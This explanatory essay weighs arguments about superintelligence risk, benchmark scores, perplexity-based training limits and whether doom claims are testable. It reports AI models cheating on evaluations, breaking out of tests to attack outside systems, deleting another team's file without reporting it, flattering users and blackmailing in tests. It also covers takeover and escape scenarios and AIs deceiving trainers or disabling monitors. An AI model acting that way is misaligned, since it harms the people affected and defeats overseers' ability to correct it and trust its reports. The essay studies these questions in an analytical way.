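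These experiments weaken any argument that a superhuman AI would have no flaws that people could find. They also matter for Karnofsky's scenario, because identical copies would share their flaws, and a method that stopped one might stop millions. But the attackers could play the same unchanging opponent repeatedly. People could do that with an AI in a laboratory if they had a copy and suspected a problem, though they might not get a second attempt against one that had already escaped.

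### Do these arguments assume physical omnipotence?

*AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025) objects that arguments for catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) assume physical omnipotence. Software needs machines, electricity and materials to move anything, and an argument that goes straight from "very intelligent" to "able to do anything in the physical world" doesn't explain how the AI would get them.

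This is a fair objection to Wait But Why's claim that a superintelligence could presumably rearrange atoms with ease, and to the story in which a single remark leads to factories that kill everyone. It also applies to the argument about AI seizing control of its reward, because that argument assumes that an agent with enough possible actions can probably do anything that no theory rules out.

Karnofsky's argument is less exposed to this objection because he explains where the physical power would come from: human allies, rented property, and robots and weapons that people had already put under AI control. A critic can still doubt each of these, and Karnofsky admits that the details are speculative, but doubting that an AI could recruit enough helpers is different from accusing him of assuming omnipotence. The objection does not apply to gradual disempowerment, in which companies and governments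 give AI control of the machines because they benefit from doing so. In titotal's story, too, human officials connect the AI to the nuclear weapons.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion, make a related objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little biologically from their prehistoric ancestors, but their knowledge and tools give them far more power. On this view, an AI does not automatically become more powerful as it becomes more intelligent, and people can concentrate on limiting the power they give it.

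The distinction most weakens arguments that infer control of the world from intelligence alone. The chess results support it, since removing a program's queen reduces its power without changing its skill. But they also show that skill and power are not independent, because the more skilful player can often win back the missing material. The objection is also a difficulty for Karnofsky's estimate, which counts workers but not tanks or power stations. A population of AI systems as large and as skilled as humanity could still be weak if people kept control of everything it needed.

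Kulveit and colleagues can fully accept the distinction. They worry that people will not keep that control, because a company that limits what its AI may do will lose business to one that does not. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy would then require competitors, including rival governments, to limit their AI together.

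## Is "smarter than any human" a single scale?

Even people who distinguish intelligence from power usually treat intelligence as something that one system can have more of than another. Some critics argue that intelligence is not a single quantity and that "smarter than any human" therefore does not describe anything that could exist.

### Ladders and squirrels

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to picturing intelligence as a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, geniuses near the top and room above them for machines. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus on such a ladder, because each animal's mind combines different abilities. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond most people, but it does worse than people at almost everything else.

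Kelly also argues that abilities trade off against each other. A Swiss army knife does many jobs, but none as well as a tool made for that job. He therefore expects AI systems to exceed people in many ways, but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". After 200 years of industry, machines can outrun and outlift us, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

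Kelly is right that intelligence isn't a single ladder, but his conclusion doesn't follow. If remembering where acorns are buried counts as intelligence, we can't rank people above squirrels overall. People still decide what happens to the forest, because they are better at the things that give them control over it, such as making tools and organising in large groups.

The argument about trade-offs has a similar gap. A general AI may be worse than a specialised system at every task and still be much better than humans. It also doesn't need to have every skill itself, because it can run a chess program when it has to play chess.

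Some of Kelly's evidence is also out of date. He found no sign that AI was improving exponentially on any measure, but the length of the software tasks that AI can complete now doubles every few months. He also asked why people could not already be at the maximum of intelligence, but in chess, at least, computers have surpassed them.

### Ranking without a common scale

We can sometimes rank two systems without measuring them on the same scale. Suppose we compare the best human experts with two imaginary AI systems on three tasks.

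| | Errors per 10,000 words translated | Chess rating | Hours to find a software flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human experts | 12 | 2,850 | 40 |
| System A | 3 | 3,600 | 10 |
| System B | 5 | 3,200 | 2 |

A and B both do better than the experts in every column, so they rank above the experts even though nobody knows how to add translation errors to chess points. A is better than B at translation and chess, while B finds software flaws faster, so we can't rank A against B without deciding how much each task matters. A, B and the experts are therefore only partially ordered, like lists of powers.

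So an AI could be better than people at everything relevant even if no possible system is the most intelligent. There might be many systems like A and B, each with some advantage over every other.

Whether one agent ranks above another depends on which tasks we count. If we counted every environment that a computer could simulate, not even AIXI would beat a very stupid agent in all of them. If we added a column for folding laundry, and people were better at it, neither A nor B would still rank above them.

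This is why the usual definitions of superintelligence require it to be better than humans only at *nearly* all tasks, but that wording makes whether a system qualifies depend on how we count tasks. If a system loses to people at one task in a hundred, and we divide that task into a hundred smaller ones, the system now loses at about half the tasks on the list. A claim about threshold capability avoids this problem by naming the tasks that matter. A bank, for example, would have reason to worry about System B regardless of its chess rating.

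Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, defines "more intelligent" within a single field of science by comparing two systems with the same knowledge and computing budget. Both systems propose a list of hypotheses for each problem, and experimenters test them. The more intelligent system is the one whose hypotheses succeed more often on average, with extra credit for putting the good ones first. This gives a single scale only after people have agreed which problems to set and how often to set each one. If one system is better at easy chemistry and the other at hard chemistry, which one ranks higher depends on the mix of problems.

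### Are people generally intelligent?

In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. For example, people are bad at chess because they can't keep enough possible moves in memory. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes his explanation of the illusion, which is that we are general only in the problems we can imagine, and "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine".

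Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He calls a system "general" if its design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks brains and today's large AI models roughly qualify. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

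LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with the time and memory they actually have, and that what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory is beside the point.

A rule that takes 30 yes-or-no facts and returns a yes-or-no answer amounts to a list of about a billion answers, one for each combination of facts. Nearly all such lists have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise it. But hardly anyone needs to learn a rule like that, so being unable to do so is not much of a handicap.

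### What the no-free-lunch theorems assume

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems show that all methods of searching for the best solution to a problem do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, provided that none of them checks the same solution twice.

A related result about prediction is easier to check. Suppose a forecaster knows whether it rained on each of the last three days and has to predict whether it will rain today. There are 16 possible records for the four days. Each possible sequence for the first three days appears in exactly two of them, one ending with rain and one ending dry. If all 16 records are equally likely, every forecasting method is right half the time, including always predicting the opposite of yesterday's weather.

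But the records are not equally likely. In most places a dry day usually follows a dry day, so predicting the same weather as yesterday works better than predicting the opposite. The theorems about search make a similar assumption, that every possible problem counts equally. Strictly, they need only that shuffling the scores among the solutions never makes a problem more or less likely. A walker looking for the highest point in a landscape does well to keep going uphill, because nearby places have similar heights. The theorems treat a landscape with its heights shuffled at random as just as likely as the real one, and there going uphill would work no better than wandering about.

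So the theorems rule out a method that is best when all problems count equally, but they don't rule out one that is better than people at real-world problems. If orderly problems count for more, as they do in the Legg-Hutter score, some agents can be better than others overall.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks can devote almost none to each, so it will do worse than a system that concentrates on a few. But this argument is decisive only if learning one task never helps with another, and reading, once learned, can be used in law, medicine and cookery.

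Goldfeder and colleagues recommend aiming for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead of general intelligence. Such an AI could learn to exceed people at anything important that people can do, and could also do useful things that people can't. By most definitions, it would already be a superintelligence or could learn to become one. The paper is therefore a better objection to the word "general" than to the idea that machines could far surpass us.

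### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch disagrees with LeCun that the human mind is narrower than we suppose. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood, just as a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. If he is right, a superintelligence would not be to us as we are to chimpanzees, because humans, unlike chimpanzees, are already universal explainers, and there is no higher kind of mind.

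This claim is hard to test, because an explanation that no person could ever follow might look like nonsense to us. But even if Deutsch is right, an AI could be far ahead of people in speed, memory and number of copies. An AI that thought a thousand times as fast as a person could do three years' thinking in little more than a day. People could in principle understand an explanation that took 500 years to read, but nobody would live long enough to finish it. A home computer from the 1980s is universal too, but it would be too slow to produce a modern weather forecast in time to be useful.

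Kelly makes the same point about computers. They are all equivalent only if we ignore time, which in practice can be "a life-or-death difference".

Deutsch answers that people can also use computers to increase their own speed and memory. They can, but if the computers did most of the thinking, people would have to trust reasoning they had no time to check. People who worry about superintelligence began with the problem of whether such reasoning could be trusted.

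Speed has its own limits, because a fast thinker still has to wait for experiments. Luuk simulated systems that make discoveries by choosing ideas and testing them. When each test took 100 times as long, even a system that always chose the best available idea needed about 95 times as long to finish. But many dangers don't depend on new experiments. The hundreds of millions of copies in Karnofsky's takeover scenario are only about as able as skilled people, so his argument doesn't require them to understand anything that we can't.

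### Decisions with no best answer

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski doubt that a machine could be much better than people at some kinds of decision. They note that nobody has found a definition of intelligence that everyone accepts, so they ask what good decisions require. Their main example is missing data.

Suppose that treatment A cures 50 percent of patients. In a trial of treatment B, 40 percent of the patients dropped out, and their outcomes are unknown. Of those who stayed, 55 percent recovered. B's true cure rate is therefore between 33 percent, if none of the missing patients recovered, and 73 percent, if all of them did. Neither a larger trial with the same dropout rate nor a cleverer analysis of the same figures would narrow this range.

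A sensible doctor can start by rejecting any *dominated* option, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. A treatment C that cured 30 percent of patients would be out, because A and B both cure more whatever happened to the missing patients. But A and B do not dominate each other, and two reasonable rules for choosing between them disagree:

- To make the worst case as good as possible, choose A, which cures 50 percent for certain, while B might cure only 33 percent.
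- To limit how much a wrong choice could cost, choose B. Choosing A could mean giving up as much as 23 percentage points, while choosing B could mean giving up at most 17.

Neither rule involves a mistake, so a more intelligent doctor would not necessarily know which to use. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who called situations with a best decision rule "rare and uninteresting".

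The doctor could assume that the missing patients were like the others, in which case B cures 55 percent and is the better choice. But Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable. Missing data is also common outside medicine. In recent American election polls, often fewer than 2 percent of the people contacted have responded.

Dominitz and Manski see no sign that the prevailing kind of AI will outperform people at these problems. This may be too pessimistic, since an AI that could quickly trace the missing patients would make better decisions than a doctor who could not, and they recognise that a different kind of data could help. But if two decision makers have the same information and neither chooses a dominated option, there may be no fact about which decided better. "Far better than people" then has no clear meaning for that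 decision, though it still has one for translation or finding software flaws.

### How much can one score tell us?

Researchers often combine many tests into a single number anyway, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives three models from late 2025 scores of about 154 (Gemini 3 Pro), 153 (Gemini 3 Flash) and 152 (GPT-5.2). Each score has an error range about 7 or 8 points wide, so the index does not show which of the three is best.

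A single score is most useful when a system that does well on one test usually does well on others. AI abilities have tended to rise together. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that as successive models got better at predicting text, they also improved at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. But the improvement is uneven. METR found that AI did much worse at tasks that call for judgment than at software tasks.

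In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using a single number to help limit the development of AI, which made how much one number can measure a practical question. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) recommended comparing models by their *perplexity*, a measure of how well they predict text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, and one that typically gives it a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*.

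Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so we could use perplexity to anticipate more of them, even if nobody knows what they will be. He expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss falls to around 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2, if the loss uses natural logarithms). He wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

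Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models' perplexity hard to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its perplexity look lower. Suppose two models both give the correct next word a probability of 1/4. If one model treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although both models predict the word equally well.

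### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own figures and a reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Most importantly, loss measures only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It does not measure what the model gains from *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which developers reward it for things like solving problems and writing working code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

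| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Whether GPT-4.5 or o3 ranks higher depends on the measure. GPT-4.5 predicts text better, but o3 has the higher capability score. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

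Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, he thinks developers could change their training so that a model's loss looked worse without making the model less capable, with almost no drawback for them. Loss would then be another proxy that becomes unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. A limit on pretraining alone could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make AI depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

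OpenAI's history supports the objection that loss misses a lot. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began improving quickly again with GPT-5.3. The post also reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be partly an artefact of how the company measured perplexity.

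A limit on perplexity might still slow AI down. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52 percent as fast as they did among the best such models overall (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

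Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange might suggest, because Pachocki had proposed basing limits on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would add three: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Companies could set a separate limit for each measurement and pause when a model reached any one of those limits, without combining the measurements into a single score.

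## Can claims about superintelligence be tested?

A company that pauses when a measurement crosses a limit relies on something measurable changing before a disaster. Critics of the best-known argument that superintelligence would kill everyone complain that it gives them nothing to measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made that argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades, and Soares is its president.

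### The argument of the book

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) goes through the book's reasoning, which has roughly six steps.

| Step | Capability it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Companies grow AI by automatically adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody understands the result well enough to predict its behaviour | None beyond today's |
| 2. Training therefore gives an AI drives that only partly match what its makers wanted | None beyond today's, though the mismatch may not show until the AI has more options |
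| 3. The AI pursues these drives persistently | Skill at long tasks with unexpected obstacles |
| 4. Few such drives would leave people the resources they need | Enough power to take resources on a large scale |
| 5. If people resist, they lose | More skill, speed or numbers than the people resisting |
| 6. People cannot learn from this mistake, because they do not survive it | Enough power to make the first serious failure final |

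Step 2 relies on a comparison with evolution. Our ancestors survived better if they liked sweet things, because sweet food was rich in energy. Once people knew enough chemistry, they made sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, an AI that learned to win people's approval might discover, once it had more power, that it could drug them into expressing happiness. For step 3, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a hacking exercise in which the programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers. OpenAI's o1 model found a way to start it and finished the task. Step 4 doesn't require malice. People destroy orangutans' forests because they want the land, not because they hate orangutans.

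None of these steps requires maximal capability. Yudkowsky and Soares think even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" could win, because it could copy itself, think faster than people and work without rest. They tell a story of how a takeover might happen but do not predict that particular path, as The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explains.

The argument is still weak by the test for arguments about risk, because its conclusion is presented as nearly certain although its steps are uncertain. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, lists three questions that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. If each question had an 80 percent chance of the answer that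 Yudkowsky and Soares expect, independently of the others, the chance of disaster would be about 51 percent. That would be terrifying, but the book's title claims that disaster would be certain.

### "More theology than science"

The harshest criticism of the book is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). It was published on the website of Mechanize, a company the three founded that aims to automate all work. They would lose a great deal if governments stopped AI development, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

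Barnett and colleagues' main complaint is that the chapter on why AI would have alien drives contains a dialogue between two aliens and several scenes at an invented AI company, but almost no research on real systems. The book's online supplement does list six real cases, including models that blackmailed someone in a test, cheated on programming tasks or flattered their users. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things too, so the cases are evidence of human drives rather than alien ones.

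But the "human drives" theory is just as hard to falsify, since people have already done nearly everything harmful that a chatbot could do. Human drives might not be safe in a superintelligence either. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay observed that a single person who became superintelligent could be disastrous just by wanting different things from the rest of us.

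Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the friendliness of today's AI, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that we could dismiss anyone's good behaviour this way. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence nobody should think so. This is a good objection to treating friendliness as a sign of a plot. But we trust the colleague partly because we know how rarely people poison each other, and we have no such record for AI more capable than people.

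Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection changes only genes, which contain nothing a person learns during life, while training directly adjusts every number in a neural network. They think training is more like bringing up a child. Children who grow up where everyone thinks it is wrong to charge interest on loans will very probably think so too. This argument greatly weakens the sucralose example, though it does not show how an AI would behave in situations very different from its training.

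The deepest disagreement is about trial and error. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them. They expect this to continue, because AI will pass through many stages between powerless and unstoppable. They compare the middle stages to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that many of the problems with superintelligence do not appear in weaker systems, and that an AI with the wrong goal would try to stop people from changing it.

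### Three complaints about testing

When critics call the case for disaster "unfalsifiable", they may mean any of three things.

They may mean that no possible observation could count against it, but the book's main claim would be false if companies built a superintelligence with present methods and people were still thriving fifty years later. Somebody could defend the claim by suggesting that the AI was still waiting to act, so a testable version has to include a date.

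They may mean that no observation could count against it *before* the disaster. This is a more serious complaint, because nobody would be left to learn from the decisive test. But scientists have the same difficulty with nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. They can't start a nuclear war to test it, but they can study smoke from large forest fires and measure how much the Earth cools after a volcanic eruption. If eruptions had no effect on temperature, that would be evidence against the theory. Likewise, an argument with six steps can be wrong at any one of them, and some of the steps are about AI that already exists, so they can be tested now.

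Or they may mean that believers answer every difficulty by insisting that a superintelligence would find a way. The complaint is justified where believers do argue this way.

### How "it would find a way" loses its meaning

Suppose Ann tells Ben that a superintelligence could escape from any computer. Ben asks what it would do if the computer had no internet connection, and Ann answers that it would persuade a guard to help. If nobody could communicate with it, she says, it would find some method that people haven't thought of. If physicists proved that no signal could leave the room, it would discover physics that they had missed. Ben then asks what she would conclude if the AI tried everything and failed, and she says she would conclude that it wasn't really a superintelligence.

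Ann can no longer be wrong, but only because she now means that an AI able to escape from any computer could escape from any computer. Ben can't learn from her claim whether anyone could build such an AI, or whether the AI in his laboratory is dangerous.

Ann's answers have a more sensible idea behind them. MIRI argues that developers cannot predict every strategy a superintelligence would think of, because they aren't superhuman themselves. Attackers regularly find flaws that defenders missed, so people should be very unsure whether their defences would hold. Ann wrongly treats this uncertainty as a guarantee that the AI would succeed.

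She can make her claim testable again by naming a finite level of capability. She might say that an AI as good at finding flaws as a hundred leading security researchers working for a year could escape from the system where a particular company keeps its models. The company could test this by hiring the researchers to look for a way out. If they found none, Ben would have good evidence against her. If they found one, she would still have to show that an AI was likely to reach their level. AI Impacts likewise treats the whole case for disaster as a matter of quantities, such as how much more capable AI is than its opponents and how easily it could cause destruction.

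### An ideal that engineers can measure against

Barnett and colleagues compare the book to theology partly because it is about "nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings". But scientists often learn from ideal things that nobody could build. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the most efficient heat engine possible, which turns heat into useful work while losing as little as it can. The largest fraction of the heat that any engine can convert is

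1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot)

where the temperatures are those of the engine's surroundings and its source of heat, measured in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). For a power station with steam at 873 kelvins (600 °C) and cooling water at 293 kelvins (20 °C), the maximum is about 66 percent.

No real engine reaches this limit, because an ideal one would have to run infinitely slowly, but engineers still find the limit useful. If a power station converts 45 percent of its heat into work, better design could gain at most another 21 percentage points at those temperatures. If an inventor claims 70 percent at the same temperatures, either the claim is mistaken or a law of physics is wrong. Unlike some of Norton's misleading limits, the ideal engine is a good guide to real engines that come close to it.

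Carnot's formula is testable because it rules out heat engines above a certain efficiency, which anyone can calculate from measured temperatures. The claim that "a superintelligence would find a way" rules out no outcome. AIXI's score sets a maximum, but nobody can calculate it. The proved limit on how fast any method can multiply large matrices is much closer to Carnot's formula, since a faster method would refute it.

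### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can predict that an AI would defeat us without knowing exactly how, just as we can be sure that the chess program Stockfish will beat any human without knowing which moves it will play. They call predicting the winner an "easy call" and predicting the details of a takeover a "hard call". *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes the same point with AlphaZero, another chess program. Its author would bet a life's savings that AlphaZero could win a hundred games before all the world's grandmasters, working together, won one.

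A prediction can be tested even if it leaves out the details. Chess ratings, for example, predict a player's results against an opponent without predicting the moves. A player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99 percent, so if the two drew most of their games, the ratings would be wrong.

But we are confident about Stockfish because it has played a great many games from a fair starting position. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces that cannot get through Black's defences. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White, but a human can easily see that it is a draw, and no player could win it, however clever. A big enough handicap also changes the result. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal describes beating Stockfish after starting with an extra queen. To predict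 who would win a conflict with AI, we would need to know what position each side started in, and there are no earlier conflicts to learn from.

### Is optimism any easier to test?

Defenders of the book can also reply that "everything will go well" is just as hard to test in advance. They are right, and this counts against Barnett and colleagues where they are confident that trial and error will keep working. Their evidence comes from models too weak to resist correction, so they too are forecasting the behavior of systems that do not exist yet.

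The reply weakens the case for confident optimism more than it supports Yudkowsky and Soares. Someone who doubts that everyone will die might still expect a disaster that most people survive, or have no firm opinion. MIRI warns against assuming that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones because we don't know what a superintelligence would do. That warning is fair, but our ignorance doesn't make bad outcomes nearly certain either. MIRI argues that they are nearly certain because most possible goals would be very bad for us, but counting goals is no more reliable here than in the theorems about power-seeking.

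A last reply is that a claim nobody can test yet may still be true. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. Anyone who rejected the prediction in 1950 because nobody had detected a wave would have been wrong. But physicists had good reason to take the prediction seriously, because the same theory had passed other tests, such as explaining Mercury's orbit.

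Being untestable for now is no evidence that a claim is false, but it limits how confident anyone should be in it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively. Another commenter on the essay argues that logic can be enough, since a person who can think of a way to deceive the trainers should expect a superhuman AI to think of it too. This shows that an AI could deceive its trainers, but to show that one probably would, we need to find consequences of the theory that we can check now.

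### Predictions that could fail

Such consequences matter because optimists and pessimists about AI largely agree about the present. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests on a popular podcast said about AI risk. On extinction, the two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, but rarely about current facts.

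Anyone who accepts the book's argument has some reason to expect the following, and each could turn out to be false:

1. AI systems will break rules to reach a goal, even when nobody has told them to.
2. They will do so more often as they become more capable.
3. When people correct this behaviour in one situation, it will return in others.
4. AI systems will resist correction, for example by disabling whatever monitors them.

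Evidence so far supports the first prediction. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers tests where models had to find a hidden code by hacking into a simulated system. Every model that AISI checked for cheating sometimes broke the rules, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the system that ran the test. In one task, which a setup mistake had made impossible, the model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

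The same month, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. This is strong evidence that AI will pursue a goal in ways its makers did not want. But it doesn't favour Yudkowsky and Soares over their critics, because Barnett and colleagues also list cheating among the most plausible risks.

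### Do more capable models cheat more?

AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models become more capable, and concluded that cheating depends heavily on how each company trains its models. But in September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that this new OpenAI model took forbidden actions in simulated tests more often than two of its predecessors.

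The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives 20 models 25 ordinary tasks and records how often they cheat. In one case, an agent that had to free space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. Some of the results, including several from Faisal's account, are below.

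| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These figures count against the second prediction, at least in its simplest form, because some of the most capable models cheated least. They are also imprecise. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

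### Does correction last?

Telling models not to cheat only partly works. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 percent without a warning to 8.5 percent under the strictest warning, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning.

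Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. A third of them cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, and 34 percent did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. When agents started a new problem, 70 percent cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had not. This supports the third prediction, although agents that copy each other might just be learning what their task allows.

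Training seems to reduce cheating more than warnings do. The cheating rate on Gray Swan's test fell from 14.1 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private to prevent their use in training, so the improvement probably carried over to tasks the model had not seen. Barnett and colleagues would expect this from trial and error.

The evidence on the fourth prediction is mostly reassuring so far. By mid-2026, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had collected 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived somebody. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and they appeared far from able to survive a determined attempt to shut them down. But AISI found that models asked about their own cheating described it as wrong less than half the time, so overseers cannot rely on confessions.

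### Which side does the evidence favour?

How much a result favours one side depends on how likely each side thought it was. Suppose pessimists had given a 60 percent chance that cheating would rise with capability, and optimists 30 percent. If it doesn't rise, someone who started out evenly divided between the two views should lower their probability for the pessimists' view from 50 percent to about 36 percent (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.7)), which is a real change but far from a refutation. If the pessimists had expected companies to train away the cheating they could see, both sides might have given the same probability, and the result wouldn't favour either view.

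MIRI holds that training changes an AI's surface behaviour without giving it the right goals. It compares safety tests to judging whether someone would abuse power by watching them play a board game when they know they are being watched. Low rates of cheating therefore fit MIRI's theory as well as they fit its critics', unless MIRI says in advance how low a rate would count against its theory. The evidence from 2026 favours Barnett and colleagues on whether developers can reduce bad behaviour in present systems, but it hardly bears on whether a system that could defeat us would try to.

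In a fairer test, both sides would agree on a set of private tasks that models do not recognise as tests. Before seeing the results, each side would predict how often the next generation of models will cheat when cheating would benefit them and nobody seems to be watching. If corrections made to weaker models kept working as capability rose, without developers having to repeat them, pessimists would have to lower their estimates. If the corrections failed at each new level, optimists could no longer rely on the early stages to make the later ones safe.
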